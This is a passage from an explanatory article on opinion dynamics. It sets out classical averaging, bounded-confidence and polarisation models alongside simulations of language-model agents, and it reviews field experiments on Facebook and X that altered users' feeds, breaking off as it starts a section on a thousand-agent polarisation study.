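# Polarisation and homogenisation of opinion in networks of AI agents and people

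## How opinions change in a network: models and measures

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change through repeated influence. Social psychologists and mathematicians began it in the 1950s to study groups of people, and physicists, economists and computer scientists have since added many models. Researchers study whether the group as a whole reaches consensus, where nearly everyone ends in the same position, polarisation, where the group divides into opposed camps, or fragmentation, where it divides into several clusters that need not be opposed.

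Some or all members of the group can now be AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads messages, forms a stated opinion and acts, for example by posting or replying. A "stated opinion" is only the position the agent expresses when prompted, and the term does not imply that the agent holds a belief as a person does. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) treats AI agents both as stand-ins for people in simulations and as a population to study in its own right. In either case, a group of agents can go wrong by polarising or by homogenising, which means losing variety in its opinions or in the reasons and wording given for them.

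### Nodes, ties and one round of influence

Models of opinion change represent a population as a network. Each node is a person or an agent, and each tie is a channel of influence between two nodes. Ties can run one way, as when one user follows another who does not follow back. Node $i$ has an opinion $x_i(t)$, a number that can change from one round $t$ to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0 might mean complete opposition and 1 complete support. Many models use −1 to 1 instead, so that zero means neutral and the sign shows which side the node favours. Simpler models allow only two opinions, just as each atom in the Ising model of magnetism points either up or down. Models of spreading behaviour often use an adoption threshold, which is the share or number of a person's contacts who must adopt a behaviour before that person does.

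The remaining part of a model is the update rule, which describes how a person or agent changes an opinion after receiving messages from others. Classical models define this rule with a formula, but nobody has written down the rule for AI agents.

What researchers do write down is the procedure around the language model. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave each of 25 agents a persona, a description of a character for the agent to play. It consisted of a role, a firm or open disposition, and a starting stance on a contested topic. In the first round each agent wrote a statement that fitted its stance. From the second round on, an agent's prompt contained the persona, the topic, the agent's own previous reasoning and the previous reasoning of its neighbours, whose roles and stances stayed hidden. The model wrote a new statement. A separate model, which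 received only the topic and that statement, then placed it on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). All agents updated at the same moment, and their new texts became the input to the next round:

$$\text{text}_i(t)=\text{LLM}\big(\text{persona}_i,\ \text{topic},\ \text{text}_i(t-1),\ \text{neighbours' texts}(t-1)\big),\qquad x_i(t)=\text{score}\big(\text{text}_i(t)\big)$$

The number $x_i(t)$ is a score that researchers assign to the agent's text after it is written. The agent does not store this score, and agents influence each other through words. Researchers can only infer the update rule from how the scores change.

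Language-model agents can also change their opinions without interacting, whereas in most classical models a person without contacts keeps the same opinion forever. When Fadel and colleagues ran their agents alone, each with access only to its own earlier text, the variance of the stances fell by an average of 44% over ten rounds. Interaction had an additional effect, since groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. But much of the convergence occurred without interaction, and one likely source is model leaning, the direction in which a language model's answers tend to move whatever opinion it started with. Showing that agents converged because they persuaded one another therefore requires a comparison with the same agents run alone.

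### Averaging leads to agreement

The simplest update rule is repeated averaging, which J. R. P. French proposed in 1956 and Morris DeGroot developed in 1974. Person $i$ gives every member $j$ of the group a weight $a_{ij}$. The weights are zero or positive, they add up to one, and they include the weight that people place on their own opinion. The next opinion is the weighted average:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

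If four people with opinions 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 each give all four opinions equal weight, everyone moves to 0.5 in one round and stays there. With unequal weights or a sparser network, consensus takes longer but is still the usual result. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows that every starting point leads to consensus if and only if, after enough rounds, any two people both put some weight on the same person, directly or through others. Two groups that ignore each other fail this condition and settle on separate positions. Two people who each copy the other completely also fail it, and they swap opinions for ever.

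When a network in which influence runs equally in both directions reaches consensus, the final opinion is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by the total strength of each person's ties. Well-connected people therefore have more influence on the outcome. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) takes this result as its starting point.

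Averaging also keeps every opinion within the group's starting range, provided that no weight is negative. This is because a weighted average cannot be smaller than the smallest number averaged or larger than the largest. If opinions start between 0.2 and 0.7, they remain between 0.2 and 0.7 after every round. Averaging alone therefore cannot turn a group of moderates into a group of extremists.

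This was a problem for the early theory, because real communities do split. Robert Abelson, who worked on a continuous-time version of the averaging model, asked in 1964 "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", that is, a population with two peaks of opinion. The models below use different assumptions to produce that outcome.

### Staying attached to a first opinion

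Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen assumed that people never quite let go of where they started. In their model each person has a susceptibility $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. A share $\lambda_i$ of the new opinion comes from averaging, and the rest comes from the person's initial opinion, which returns in every round:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

With $\lambda_i=1$ for everyone, this is DeGroot's rule again. With $\lambda_i=0.5$ and equal weights, the four people at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 move to 0.25, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75 and stay there. Their opinions are closer together but still differ, and their order is unchanged. No opinion leaves the starting range, because the right-hand side is again an average with no negative weights.

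Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third does not listen to anyone. The group settles at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under plain averaging with the same weights, all four would have ended at 75, because the others would keep moving towards the third person, whose opinion never changes. When some people stay attached to their initial opinions, the group generally keeps disagreeing, though it need not split into camps. It reaches consensus only if the attached people agreed from the beginning.

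The persona prompt of an AI agent loosely resembles this kind of attachment. It repeats the assigned stance in every round, but nobody sets the weight that the stance receives. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly by placing Friedkin–Johnsen agents and language-model agents in one network, with starting stances drawn from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Populations of language-model agents ended less polarised than populations of Friedkin–Johnsen agents, largely because the language-model agents gave up their initial positions. The paper uses the averaging argument above to prove that the opinions of Friedkin–Johnsen agents stay within the scale. For language-model agents, the proof relies only on the fact that the scoring function cannot return a number outside −1 to 1, so it does not guarantee that these agents stay inside the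 range where they began.

### Listening only to those nearby

Another answer to Abelson is that people disregard opinions too far from their own. The confidence bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference of opinion at which one party still influences the other. In the model of Hegselmann and Krause, every person in each round takes the plain average of all opinions within the bound, their own included:

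$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad I_i(t)=\{\,j:\ |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $|I_i(t)|$ is the number of people within the bound. The rule still averages opinions, but the weights now depend on the opinions themselves, which can prevent consensus.

In the example of the four people, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the person at 0 averages the opinions 0 and 0.2 and moves to 0.1. The person at 0.2 averages the same two opinions, since 0.8 is 0.6 away, and also moves to 0.1. Similarly, the people at 0.8 and 1 both move to 0.9. The two camps are now 0.8 apart, well over the bound of 0.3, so opinions stop changing. With $\varepsilon=1$, everyone takes account of everyone else, and all four move to 0.5 in one step.

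With an intermediate bound, people in the middle can link the two extremes. When $\varepsilon=0.6$, the people at 0.2 and 0.8 can just influence each other, but those at 0 and 1 cannot. After one round the opinions are 0.1, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.9, after two they are 0.37, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, and after three everyone is at 0.5. The two moderates carried influence between the people who started at 0 and 1, who could not influence each other directly until their opinions had moved to 0.37 and 0.63.

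Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, used the same idea with random meetings between pairs. If two people who meet differ by no more than the bound, each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other, with $\mu$ at most one half:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\mu\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)],\qquad x_j(t+1)=x_j(t)+\mu\,[x_i(t)-x_j(t)]$$

In a bounded-confidence model with pairwise meetings, two people move closer only if their opinions differ by less than a set bound. Opinions converge when the bound is high and form several clusters when it is low. According to the review by Starnini and colleagues, complete consensus sets in at a bound of 0.5 for very large populations with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the threshold is near 0.2 if the average number of contacts grows without limit as the population grows, and 0.5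 if that number stays fixed. The speed of adjustment can also matter. When people move in small steps, those with intermediate opinions stay in between for longer and have time to draw in others who would otherwise have ended in an outlying cluster.

It is uncertain whether people follow such a rule. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette that the same review describes, participants most often kept their opinion. Whether they changed it depended on the difference in confidence between the two parties, and the distance between their opinions had little effect. However, a survey experiment on the redistribution of wealth by Balietti and colleagues found that people converged more with peers to whom they felt close. The reviewers count this as support for bounded confidence, but it is indirect support at best, since people can feel close to someone they disagree with.

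### Moving apart

Bounded confidence explains how a population whose opinions are already spread out can separate into clusters, but not how opinions grow more extreme, because each step still averages existing opinions. A model needs either repulsion or reinforcement to make opinions more extreme.

Repulsion corresponds to what psychologists call the backfire effect, movement away from an opposing view after exposure to it. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard added it to Deffuant's model in 2005 with a second threshold $r$, larger than the confidence bound. Two people who differ by less than the bound attract each other, and between the thresholds nothing happens. Beyond $r$, each moves away:

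$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\mu\,[x_i(t)-x_j(t)]\qquad\text{if } |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|>r$$

With $r=0.7$ and $\mu=0.1$, a meeting between members of the two camps from the earlier example moves one from 0.1 to 0.02 and the other from 0.9 to 0.98. Both are now outside the original range of 0.1 to 0.9, and each such meeting makes the next push stronger. Only the ends of the scale stop this process, so models of this kind have to impose limits. If the two thresholds coincide, so that every meeting either attracts or repels, the only possible end states are consensus and two uniform opposed camps.

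There is little evidence that people move away from opinions they disagree with. Starnini and colleagues discuss experiments by Takács and colleagues in which participants saw opinions at varying distances from their own. Participants moved towards the other opinion more often than away from it, and neither distance nor dislike of the source reliably produced a backfire. A follow-up study found weak signs of negative influence, and only where strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. In a field experiment on Twitter, however, conservatives became more conservative after exposure to opposing content, so the effect is probably real in some settings, but it seems risky to build a general theory of polarisation on it.

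Reinforcement requires no hostility. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, whose model is usually dated to its journal publication in 2020, let opinions take any positive or negative value, with zero as neutral. The opinion of person $i$ changes continuously at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+K\sum_j A_{ij}(t)\,\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

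The first term pulls person $i$'s opinion back to neutral when nobody is in contact with them. The sum adds up the influence of current contacts, where $A_{ij}(t)=1$ if $j$ is influencing $i$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The parameter $K$ sets the strength of social influence. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so a contact with a positive opinion pushes $i$ in the positive direction even if $i$ already holds the more extreme view, and the push levels off for very extreme contacts. The parameter $\alpha$, called controversialness, determines how strongly a moderate contact can push.

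In this model, contact between like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme, while contact between people on opposite sides moderates them. For example, with $K=3$ and $\alpha=3$, two people in constant contact who both start at 0.5 each receive a push of about 2.7 away from neutral and a pull of 0.5 back towards it. Both opinions rise until the forces balance near 3, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.5. If one person started at −0.5 instead, both would move to zero.

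The other half of the model concerns who meets whom. The chance that an active person $i$ contacts $j$ falls with the distance between their opinions:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{|x_i-x_j|^{-\beta}}{\sum_k |x_i-x_k|^{-\beta}}$$

This is homophily, the tendency to connect with those who are similar, and $\beta$ measures its strength. At $\beta=0$ people choose contacts at random.

Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with starting opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1, and found three outcomes. With low controversialness ($\alpha=0.05$), all opinions converged to zero, a neutral consensus. With $\alpha=3$ and no homophily ($\beta=0$), the whole population ended up on one side, and many opinions moved far beyond the starting range. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=3$, the population split into two groups whose opinions moved away from zero in opposite directions. For moderate homophily, this polarised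 state eventually gives way to one in which everyone is on the same side, but its lifetime grows at least exponentially with $\beta$, so in practice it can outlast any simulation.

The authors also derived the point at which neutral consensus breaks down when homophily is absent:

$$\alpha_c\simeq\frac{1}{(1+r)\,K\,m\,\langle a\rangle}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the probability that a contact is mutual (not the repulsion threshold), $m$ is the number of people an active person contacts, and $\langle a\rangle$ is the average activity. With the values used in the simulations, the radicalisation threshold is roughly 0.54. More contacts, more activity and stronger influence all lower it, so a busier network can radicalise over a less controversial topic.

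The model also resembled Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion in two respects: the most active users held the most extreme positions, and users' opinions matched those of their contacts. The match is qualitative, and the two comparisons used different parameter values.

Repulsion and reinforcement can both produce two camps at opposite extremes, but they imply different remedies. Showing people the other side makes the split worse if repulsion drives it, but should help if reinforcement among the like-minded does. The evidence from people somewhat favours reinforcement. In a British experiment that Starnini and colleagues report, people discussed immigration policy over Zoom, and opinions became more extreme after discussion in like-minded groups. Affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political camp rather than disagreement on issues, also rose in those groups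 but fell in mixed ones. Even under reinforcement, contact has limits as a remedy. In one extension of the Baumann model, occasional random ties weakened the separation between camps, but too many led to radicalisation, similar to the one-sided outcome at $\beta=0$.

### When ties change along with opinions

Homophily can operate through rewiring, a change in who is connected to whom while opinions are also changing. The standard illustration is the adaptive voter model, in which everyone holds one of two opinions. In each step a randomly chosen person looks at one contact. If the two disagree, then with probability $p$ the person drops the tie and connects to someone who agrees, and otherwise the person adopts the contact's opinion. For a large network with $\langle k\rangle$ ties per person on average, the outcome changes at

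$$p_c=\frac{\langle k\rangle-2}{\langle k\rangle-1}$$

With four ties per person, the threshold for cutting ties rather than copying is two thirds. When people mostly copy, a finite population stays mixed for a long time and then reaches consensus. When they cut ties more often than the threshold, the network splits into two groups, and everyone within each group agrees. The split comes entirely from people changing whom they are connected to, since nobody in this model dislikes anyone or becomes more extreme.

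Jiang and colleagues found something similar with AI agents. After every round, each agent in their network reconnected to the five others whose expressed opinions were closest to its own original stance. Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every mixture of formula-driven and language-model agents, and they resulted from the rewiring rule rather than the shape of the initial network. In any simulation where the designer makes agents connect to those who agree with them, we can learn little about the agents from the appearance of like-minded clusters.

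Such clusters are echo chambers if the people or agents in them mostly meet views like their own and have their views reinforced. If a network splits into two dense communities, such as two workplaces, with the same mixture of opinions in each, neither is an echo chamber. *Social Physics* (2026) lists selective exposure, homophily, reinforcement and exclusion among the components of echo chambers, and notes that the evidence in people varies by platform and topic. Echo chambers need not be the cause of polarisation when the two occur together. In the Baumann model, the same ingredients produce both at once.

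### Measuring a split

The most common measure of polarisation is the variance of opinions across the network, or polarisation index:

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

$N$ is the number of members and $\bar{x}$ is their average opinion. The index is zero under consensus and largest when half the population is at each end of the scale. Its maximum is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so figures from studies with different scales are not comparable without conversion.

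The four people in the earlier example start at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, so $P=0.68/4=0.17$. After the round with a confidence bound of 0.3, they are at 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, each 0.4 from the mean, so $P=0.16$. They have formed two camps that agree completely within themselves and do not communicate with each other, but a researcher who looked only at variance would report a small decline in polarisation.

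Musco and colleagues make the same criticism of variance, using an example with six people. Opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a larger variance than three people at −0.5 and three at 0.5, though most observers would call the second group more polarised. They recommend measures of grouping, such as Sarle's bimodality coefficient, $(\gamma^2+1)/\kappa$. Here $\gamma$ is the skewness of the distribution (how lopsided it is) and $\kappa$ is its kurtosis (how much weight lies in the tails). The coefficient is 0.58 for their even spread and 1 for the two blocs. For the four people, it rises from 0.82 to 1 as the camps form, a change that the variance does not capture.

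The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about a model. Under DeGroot averaging, the variance of opinions shrinks towards zero. Musco and colleagues instead tracked the average share of a person's contacts who are on the same side of the mean, and this rose over time on every network they plotted, including the Facebook friendship networks of two American universities. As opinions converge, the small differences that remain line up with the communities in the network. Measures like this ignore scale by design, so camps at 0.499 and 0.501 count as just as polarised as camps at 0 and 1. Musco and colleagues defend this on the ground that people perceive polarisation through groups more than through absolute distance. That may be true, but a study of whether agents have reached practical agreement also needs the variance.

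Variance also contains no information about ties. For that researchers use the neighbour correlation index (NCI), which Cinus and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced to measure echo chambers. First take the average opinion $n_i$ of each member's neighbours, where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. Then compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between members' own opinions and these averages:

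$$n_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}x_j,\qquad \text{NCI}=\rho(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{n})$$

The NCI runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the four people have ended at 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If each person is tied only to the other member of the same camp, every neighbour average equals the person's own opinion and the NCI is 1. If each person is instead tied only to one member of the opposite camp, the NCI is −1. The polarisation index is 0.16 in both cases.

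The NCI can be high even when the population disagrees. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) interprets a value of 1 as agreement among all participants in the network, but the two camps just described have an NCI of 1 although their opinions are 0.8 apart. When everyone holds the same opinion, the NCI is undefined, because a correlation requires variation. The index is also useless in a network where everyone is connected to everyone else. In such a network, the higher a person's opinion is, the lower the average opinion of their neighbours, so the NCI is always −1 unless all opinions are equal.

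People's immediate surroundings can also become uniform well before the population as a whole divides, as happened in the simulations of *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026). Studies of AI agents do not always distinguish this local uniformity from global division. *MTOS* (2025), a simulation of language-model agents that discuss several topics, reports the NCI alongside the change in polarisation, and treats a rise in polarisation as a sign of a stronger echo chamber. That inference also requires data on who is connected to whom, since people's opinions can move apart while they are still in contact.

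Neither index measures extremity. The variance is zero when everyone holds the same extreme opinion, and also when everyone holds the same moderate one. The average distance from the neutral point distinguishes the two cases.

### The same position for different reasons

All of these measures use a number for each member, so they don't show why someone holds a position. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache built a model in 2013 that represents those reasons. Each person holds a set of arguments, each worth +1 if it favours a proposal and −1 if it opposes it, and the person's opinion is the average of these values. Two people who each hold two arguments on each side both have an opinion of 0, even if they have no arguments in common. In that case, each can still learn new arguments from the other.

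The distinction between agents' positions and their reasons is harder to ignore with language-model agents, because they write their reasons out in full. The polarisation index would not change if a group kept its range of positions but all its agents came to use the same few arguments in nearly the same phrases, even though their arguments had homogenised. The index would fall if the agents came to agree on a position, even if they still gave varied reasons for it.

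Variance is hard to apply to text because it requires a mean, and there is no obvious way to average two paragraphs. Starnini and colleagues point out that the average difference between randomly chosen pairs of members can replace it, since this requires only a distance between two items. For texts, that distance can come from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages so that passages with similar content lie close together. Fadel and colleagues used embeddings to merge near-duplicate arguments before showing them to an agent, and added a note that the number of arguments is not a reason. Without such a step, an agent can mistake one argument repeated by ten others for ten different arguments.

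## Feed experiments with people on Facebook and X

Researchers who build social networks of AI agents often say that their agents reproduce the echo chambers and polarisation seen among people. Checking this claim requires evidence about people, and the best comes from field experiments on Facebook and X (called Twitter until 2023), in which researchers changed what some users saw and compared their attitudes with those of other users. Most of these experiments altered the feed, the stream of posts that appears when a user opens the platform. Some changes had no measurable effect on political attitudes, while others had small effects within weeks.

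### How closed people's feeds are

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020, when it had about 231 million monthly users in the country. A Facebook classifier gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Pages and groups received the average score of their audience. The researchers counted sources at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

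The median Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and the figure was almost the same among people who used Facebook every day. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed and news 6.7%, so most of the content from like-minded sources was not about politics, and such a source could be a cousin who shares the user's politics but posts about gardening.

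Political news was more divided than the feed as a whole. According to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), many political news links reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. Still, closed feeds were uncommon on Facebook. Testing whether like-minded content also reinforces people's views requires an experiment.

### The 2020 election experiments

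Academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker ran three such experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta staff helped design them, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan and colleagues report an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users who agreed to take part. For a random half of the users, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feed from 24 September to 23 December. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the freed space went to sources that leaned neither way. These users also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

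The researchers surveyed participants after the election on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable change in any of them. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread), and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight outcomes. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or more like-minded feeds, and none was significant.

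In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram for three months with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. On Facebook, participants saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content. The change did not significantly affect polarisation or other political attitudes. The third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, this cut political news by more than half and reduced participants' knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation.

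India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation* reports that Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues noticed that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed from around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. Participants in the chronological-feed experiment who kept the algorithm were therefore using an unusual version of it for part of the study, which makes the null result weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook normally runs.

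### Opposing views and the backfire effect

The main evidence that showing people opposing views in their feeds can backfire is the Twitter experiment from the previous section. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot, which used no language model, reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other political side. Participants did not know beforehand what it would repost.

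The outcome was a seven-point scale built from ten statements about policy. Republicans who received the offer ended 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats ended 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The paper also gives larger estimates for Republicans who paid attention to the bot, up to 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every weekly question about its posts. These estimates are calculated by attributing the effect on everyone who received the offer to fewer people, so they rise almost automatically as the definition of attention gets stricter. They are not independent evidence that more exposure causes more backfire, and 0.12 is the safer estimate.

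It is also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. Political leaders and commentators are more polarised than the public, so participants saw unusually partisan views from the other side. They also saw more political content overall, and Bail and colleagues could not rule out that this caused the shift.

Later evidence suggests that backfire is uncommon. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which exposure to news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiments used different message sources and measured different attitudes. The 2020 Facebook experiment raised the share of content from the other side by about a third for three months, and participants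 became neither more extreme nor more hostile, although most of that content came from accounts they had chosen to connect with. Two studies cited by Bail and colleagues had already failed to replicate an older claim that people hold a false belief more strongly when someone corrects it.

### Two experiments on X that changed attitudes

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed which posts people saw based on what the posts said. *Science* published the study in 2025. The team wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's X feed and reordered it within seconds, so they did not need the platform's permission. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship.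 Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% relative to the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 hostile posts a day that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

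Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A day after the experiment, those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could be close to zero, but the evidence is stronger because the two went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and because short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but there was no significant difference in emotions by the end.

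Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison covers only the size of the change. Nobody measured how long it lasted, and it could not have kept growing at that rate, because 2 degrees a week would exceed the whole scale within a year.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

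Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. An index of all these policy and news attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political attitude.

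Differences between the feeds help explain this. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it also began to follow more conservative activists. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so part of the algorithm's influence remains after someone leaves it. This is the rewiring described in the previous section, except that the algorithm suggests the new ties. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

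Opinion shifted towards one side rather than splitting in two. However, the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, the average distance between the parties on these issues grew, even though their dislike of each other did not.

### Why both sets of results can hold

Part of the difference comes from how much political content each experiment changed. In the Facebook experiment, the control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources and the treatment group saw 92. If about 7% of the 51 fewer posts were political, as in the median feed, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. It removed 1.24 uncivil posts a day. On X, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and the reordering removed roughly 15 hostile ones. "Hostile" and "uncivil" are different categories, but the gap is large. The Facebook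 experiment also mostly tested the effect of a post's source, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of its content.

Results also depend on the kind of attitude measured. Someone can change their mind about Zelensky or a criminal investigation without liking the other party any less. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in attitudes on such current topics but none in affective polarisation, which people form over many years. Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarisation, using posts selected for their hostility. In both studies, the attitudes that changed were closely related to the content that changed. A study that measures only one kind of attitude can miss an effect on the other, though Nyhan and colleagues measured both and found no effect on either.

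Another reason for caution about the null results is that many participants had already used Facebook for years by 2020, and three months with a different feed might not undo the effects of those years. The asymmetry on X shows how this could happen, since researchers who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect. But Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that their results differed by age or by the number of years since a person joined Facebook. A large effect could still have built up over years, but there is little direct evidence for it.

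Finally, all of these experiments changed the feeds of a few people and left everyone else's unchanged. In the Facebook experiment, the treatment group was about one in 20,000 of the platform's monthly American users. The friends of people in that group kept seeing and posting the same things as before.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that a new feed shifts a person's attitude by $d$ directly, and that people also take on a share $\lambda$ of the average shift among their contacts. If one person in a large network gets the new feed, the contacts hardly change and the total shift stays near $d$. If everyone gets it, the shift $s$ satisfies

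$$s=d+\lambda s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{d}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ the effect doubles, and with $\lambda=0.8$ it is five times as large, so a small effect on individuals is compatible with a moderate one on a whole society. If the effect on individuals is truly zero, the calculation still gives zero. None of these experiments measured $\lambda$, and a platform-wide change could also provoke reactions that reduce the effect, for instance if partisan users moved elsewhere.

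### A benchmark for simulations

A simulation's starting network should resemble people's real exposure. These experiments make it possible to check this, which is a stricter test than whether camps appear in the simulation. On Facebook, a typical user gets about half of their content from like-minded sources, and only a fifth of users get more than three quarters from them. A simulation that puts every agent in a closed cluster therefore describes an unusual minority of people.

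On the scale from −1 to 1 that many agent studies use, the thermometer shifts found by Piccardi and colleagues average between 0.04 and 0.05 after a week of exposure, and the shift among Republicans in the Twitter experiment averages 0.04 after a month. The 44% fall in variance among the agents that Fadel and colleagues ran alone would be equivalent to two camps at −0.5 and 0.5 each moving about 0.13 towards the middle. A round has no fixed length in days, so we can't compare speeds, but agents that move this far in ten rounds without reading anyone else's messages are probably more changeable than people.

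A realistic simulation should also respond differently to different changes. Removing a third of like-minded content should barely change average attitudes, while removing hostile posts should make agents slightly warmer towards the other side. Introducing an algorithm that favours one side should move some issue opinions that way, and switching it off should not promptly move them back. Exposure to opposing views should seldom backfire, so if it does for most agents, researchers need separate evidence that people would react the same way.

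The comparison is only fair if the simulated experiment has the same design as the human one, with a new feed for a few agents and the old feed for the rest. Simulations usually change the feed for every agent at once, which no experiment with people has done. The human results also come from Americans, mostly committed to a party, on two platforms in particular years. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a comment on the *Science* study by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that what was true of Twitter four years earlier might not be relevant to X today.

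## A thousand agents that split into two political camps

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) placed 1,000 AI agents in a network, gave them one political issue to discuss and let them choose whom to keep talking to. Over about 40 rounds, most agents moved away from the middle and formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. The researchers argue that such agents can approximate real social systems "without the need for any additional mechanisms or rules". They posted the study as a preprint in January 2025, revised it that May and published it in *Nature Communications* in October 2026. The figures here come from the preprint.

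### One round of the simulation

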